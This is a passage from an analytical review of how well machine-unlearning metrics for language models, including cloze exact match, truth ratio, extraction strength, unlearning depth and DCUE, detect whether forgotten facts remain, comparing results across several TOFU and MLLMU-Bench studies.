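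The low starting score probably matters more. Chen and colleagues' original model filled 13.54% of the forget-set blanks correctly, whereas Ding and colleagues' version of the same base model filled 54% on the smaller forget set. If models with the facts averaged 54% and models without them averaged 12%, their scores would hardly overlap and the AUC would be close to 1. The 0.626 therefore applies to these particular models and blanks, and better-trained models could give a very different AUC.

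Photographs may have lowered the starting score. On the forget set, the original model's cloze accuracy, multiple-choice accuracy and ROUGE-L averaged 0.26 with photographs and 0.43 with text alone. The difference between the original and retain-only models was also larger with text alone, at 0.037 compared with 0.022. Chen and colleagues don't say which version of the questions they used for the faithfulness test.

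Strict matching may also have hidden knowledge. The paper reporting these scores cites the accuracy measure from the original MLLMU-Bench paper but doesn't state its own matching rule, so it is unclear how it scored answers that were full sentences or worded differently. On the retain set, the original model filled only 8.04% of the blanks correctly, while the same model after MANU, which prunes neurons, filled 19.08%. The scores fit a total of 896 items, so that is a rise from 72 matches to 171. Pruning removes connections, so it can't teach a model anything about these people. Unless something else differed between the two evaluations, the original model probably knew many of those answers but didn't give them in a form that matched.

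None of these causes explains the multiple-choice test's AUC of only 0.604. That test appears to have 245 questions, its starting score is nearly three times as high as the fill-in-the-blank test's, and it has no wording to match. Both tests present the facts in an unfamiliar format. Chen and colleagues took the reference answers for BLEU, ROUGE-L and answer probability from the benchmark's free-form questions, which probably resemble the training text more closely. Those metrics may detect that a model has learned to reproduce an answer even when it can't use the fact elsewhere. That would still be evidence of training on the forget set, but it wouldn't show that the model could tell a stranger where Lena Forsberg lives.

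Using fill-in-the-blank questions without photographs to test models that first learned the facts well would show how much of the problem comes from the starting score. Chen and colleagues warn that the rankings may change with other models, datasets and forget-set sizes.

### What text-only models add

The two large text-only comparisons show how much a metric's faithfulness can vary between studies, though neither includes a cloze exact-match score. Both use TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, and make 10% of those authors the forgetting target. Dorna and colleagues tested 12 metrics on Llama-3.2-1B and released more than 450 models. Lee and colleagues tested 20 metrics on the same architecture, using 150 unlearned models from eight methods. Both studies had 30 models in each faithfulness pool.

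Three of their metrics need definitions:

- **Extraction strength** measures how much of the correct answer a researcher must supply before the model completes the rest word for word. If $k$ of the answer's $T$ tokens are needed, the score is $1 - k/T$.
- **Exact memorisation** is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly when it gets the correct earlier tokens each time.
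- **Truth ratio**, in the version these studies use, is $p_c/(p_c + p_w)$, where $p_c$ is the probability of a correct answer and $p_w$ is the probability of a similar but false one. A model that gives them 0.3 and 0.1 scores 0.75.

| Metric | Faithfulness, Dorna and colleagues | Faithfulness, Lee and colleagues | Relearning, Dorna and colleagues | Relearning, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
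| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.947 | 0.43 | 0.234 |
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.891 | 0.68 | 0.770 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.817 | 0.59 | 0.605 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.816 | 0.70 | 0.642 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.722 | 0.48 | 0.203 |

The 0.817 is a score for exact memorisation, not cloze exact match, although people abbreviate both as EM. Exact memorisation is the share of the reference answer's tokens that a model predicts correctly when given the correct tokens before each one. Suppose the reference answer for where Forsberg lives is "Oslo, Norway", which is split into three tokens: "Oslo", a comma and "Norway". An unlearned model answers "Stockholm, Sweden", so its cloze exact match is 0. It also gets the first token wrong in the exact memorisation test. But when the researcher supplies "Oslo", the model correctly predicts the comma and then "Norway", which requires only general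 geography. Its exact memorisation is 2/3, although it has shown no knowledge of where Forsberg lives.

Faithfulness also depends on the setting. ROUGE's faithfulness differs by about 0.07 between the two text-only studies and is higher than both, at 0.870, in Chen and colleagues' work with images. Truth ratio's faithfulness falls from about 0.95 on text to 0.814 with images. Its relearning score changes even more, from 0.43 or 0.234 on text to 0.992 with images, although the formulas aren't identical. Cloze might therefore also do better on text-only models.

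Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning*. They turned TOFU's questions into fill-in-the-blank statements, such as "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a ___" with the answer "civil engineer", and scored the models' answers with ROUGE-L recall. They don't report the raw averages, but their formulas imply these values.

| Model | Blanks, trained on the facts | Blanks, retrained without them | Questions, trained on the facts | Questions, retrained without them |
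|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

Fill-in-the-blank prompts separated the models by 6 and 10 points, and ordinary questions separated them by 5 and 9, so blanks aren't necessarily worse than questions at detecting training on the facts. But the comparison had only one model of each kind, too few to compute an AUC, and it was scored with ROUGE-L, which gives partial credit where exact match would give none.

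Miao and colleagues also report robustness of 0.97 to almost 1.00 for the blanks after further training on other data. They measured this on the retrained model, which had never learned the facts. Its score stayed low, which suggests that further training doesn't cause false alarms, but this doesn't show whether the metric would detect knowledge that an unlearning method had only hidden.

### Looking inside the model

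Lee and colleagues' unlearning depth score was the most faithful metric in their comparison, with an AUC of 0.971. It tests whether the original model can still recover a fact from the unlearned model's internal signals, and doesn't use that model's answers.

The researchers give both models the same question and correct answer. At one layer, they replace the original model's signals with the unlearned model's, at the positions that predict the answer, and measure how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls. They do the same with signals from a retain-only model, which show how large the fall should be if the fact is absent. The ratio of the two falls, limited to between 0 and 1, is the share erased at that layer:

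$$\text{share erased} = \frac{\text{fall with the unlearned model's signals}}{\text{fall with the retain-only model's signals}}$$

The final score averages this ratio over the layers that carry the fact, giving more weight to layers where the retain-only model lowers the log-probability more. Lee and colleagues tested a model unlearned by training it to prefer refusals, using one TOFU author whose genre was "historical fiction". At layer 13, the unlearned model's signals lowered the log-probability by 0.299 and the retain-only model's by 1.299, so only 23% of the fact had been removed at that layer. The final score was 0.209.

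Access to a retain-only model probably helps the metric, since the faithfulness test also measures whether models resemble ones that never learned the facts. But that can't fully explain its success, because another internal metric in the study, which compares the geometry of the models' signals, also uses a retain-only model and has an AUC of only 0.648.

A cloze test needs only the model's text output, while the depth score needs the weights of both the original and unlearned models, a retain-only model, and answers with the key words marked. Without a retain-only model, researchers can still rank unlearning methods by the average fall alone. This gave almost the same ranking of the 150 models, with a correlation of 0.994, but the average fall doesn't measure how close a model is to complete erasure.

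DCUE, a metric from Miao and colleagues, also avoids the retain-only model. It turns the stored answer into a blank only to find the words that matter. Instead of checking what the unlearned model writes, it compares the probabilities that this model and the base model from before any fine-tuning give to those words. These probabilities would differ even after perfect unlearning, because the unlearned model has also trained on the retain set. DCUE estimates that difference from similar questions that neither model has trained on and subtracts it. The result is a p-value from a KS test, with values near 1 suggesting successful forgetting.

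DCUE requires the base model, token probabilities, a set of unused questions and a language model to pick out the key words. It correctly scored the retrained models close to 1 and the original models close to 0 in every setting that Miao and colleagues tested. It is much less informative about partial forgetting, because the score is a p-value, which drops towards zero for any clear difference if the sample is large enough. When Llama-2-7B was supposed to forget 10% of the data, the original model scored about $10^{-33}$ and the gradient-ascent model about $7 \times 10^{-31}$. The second score is almost 700 times the first, but both are practically zero.
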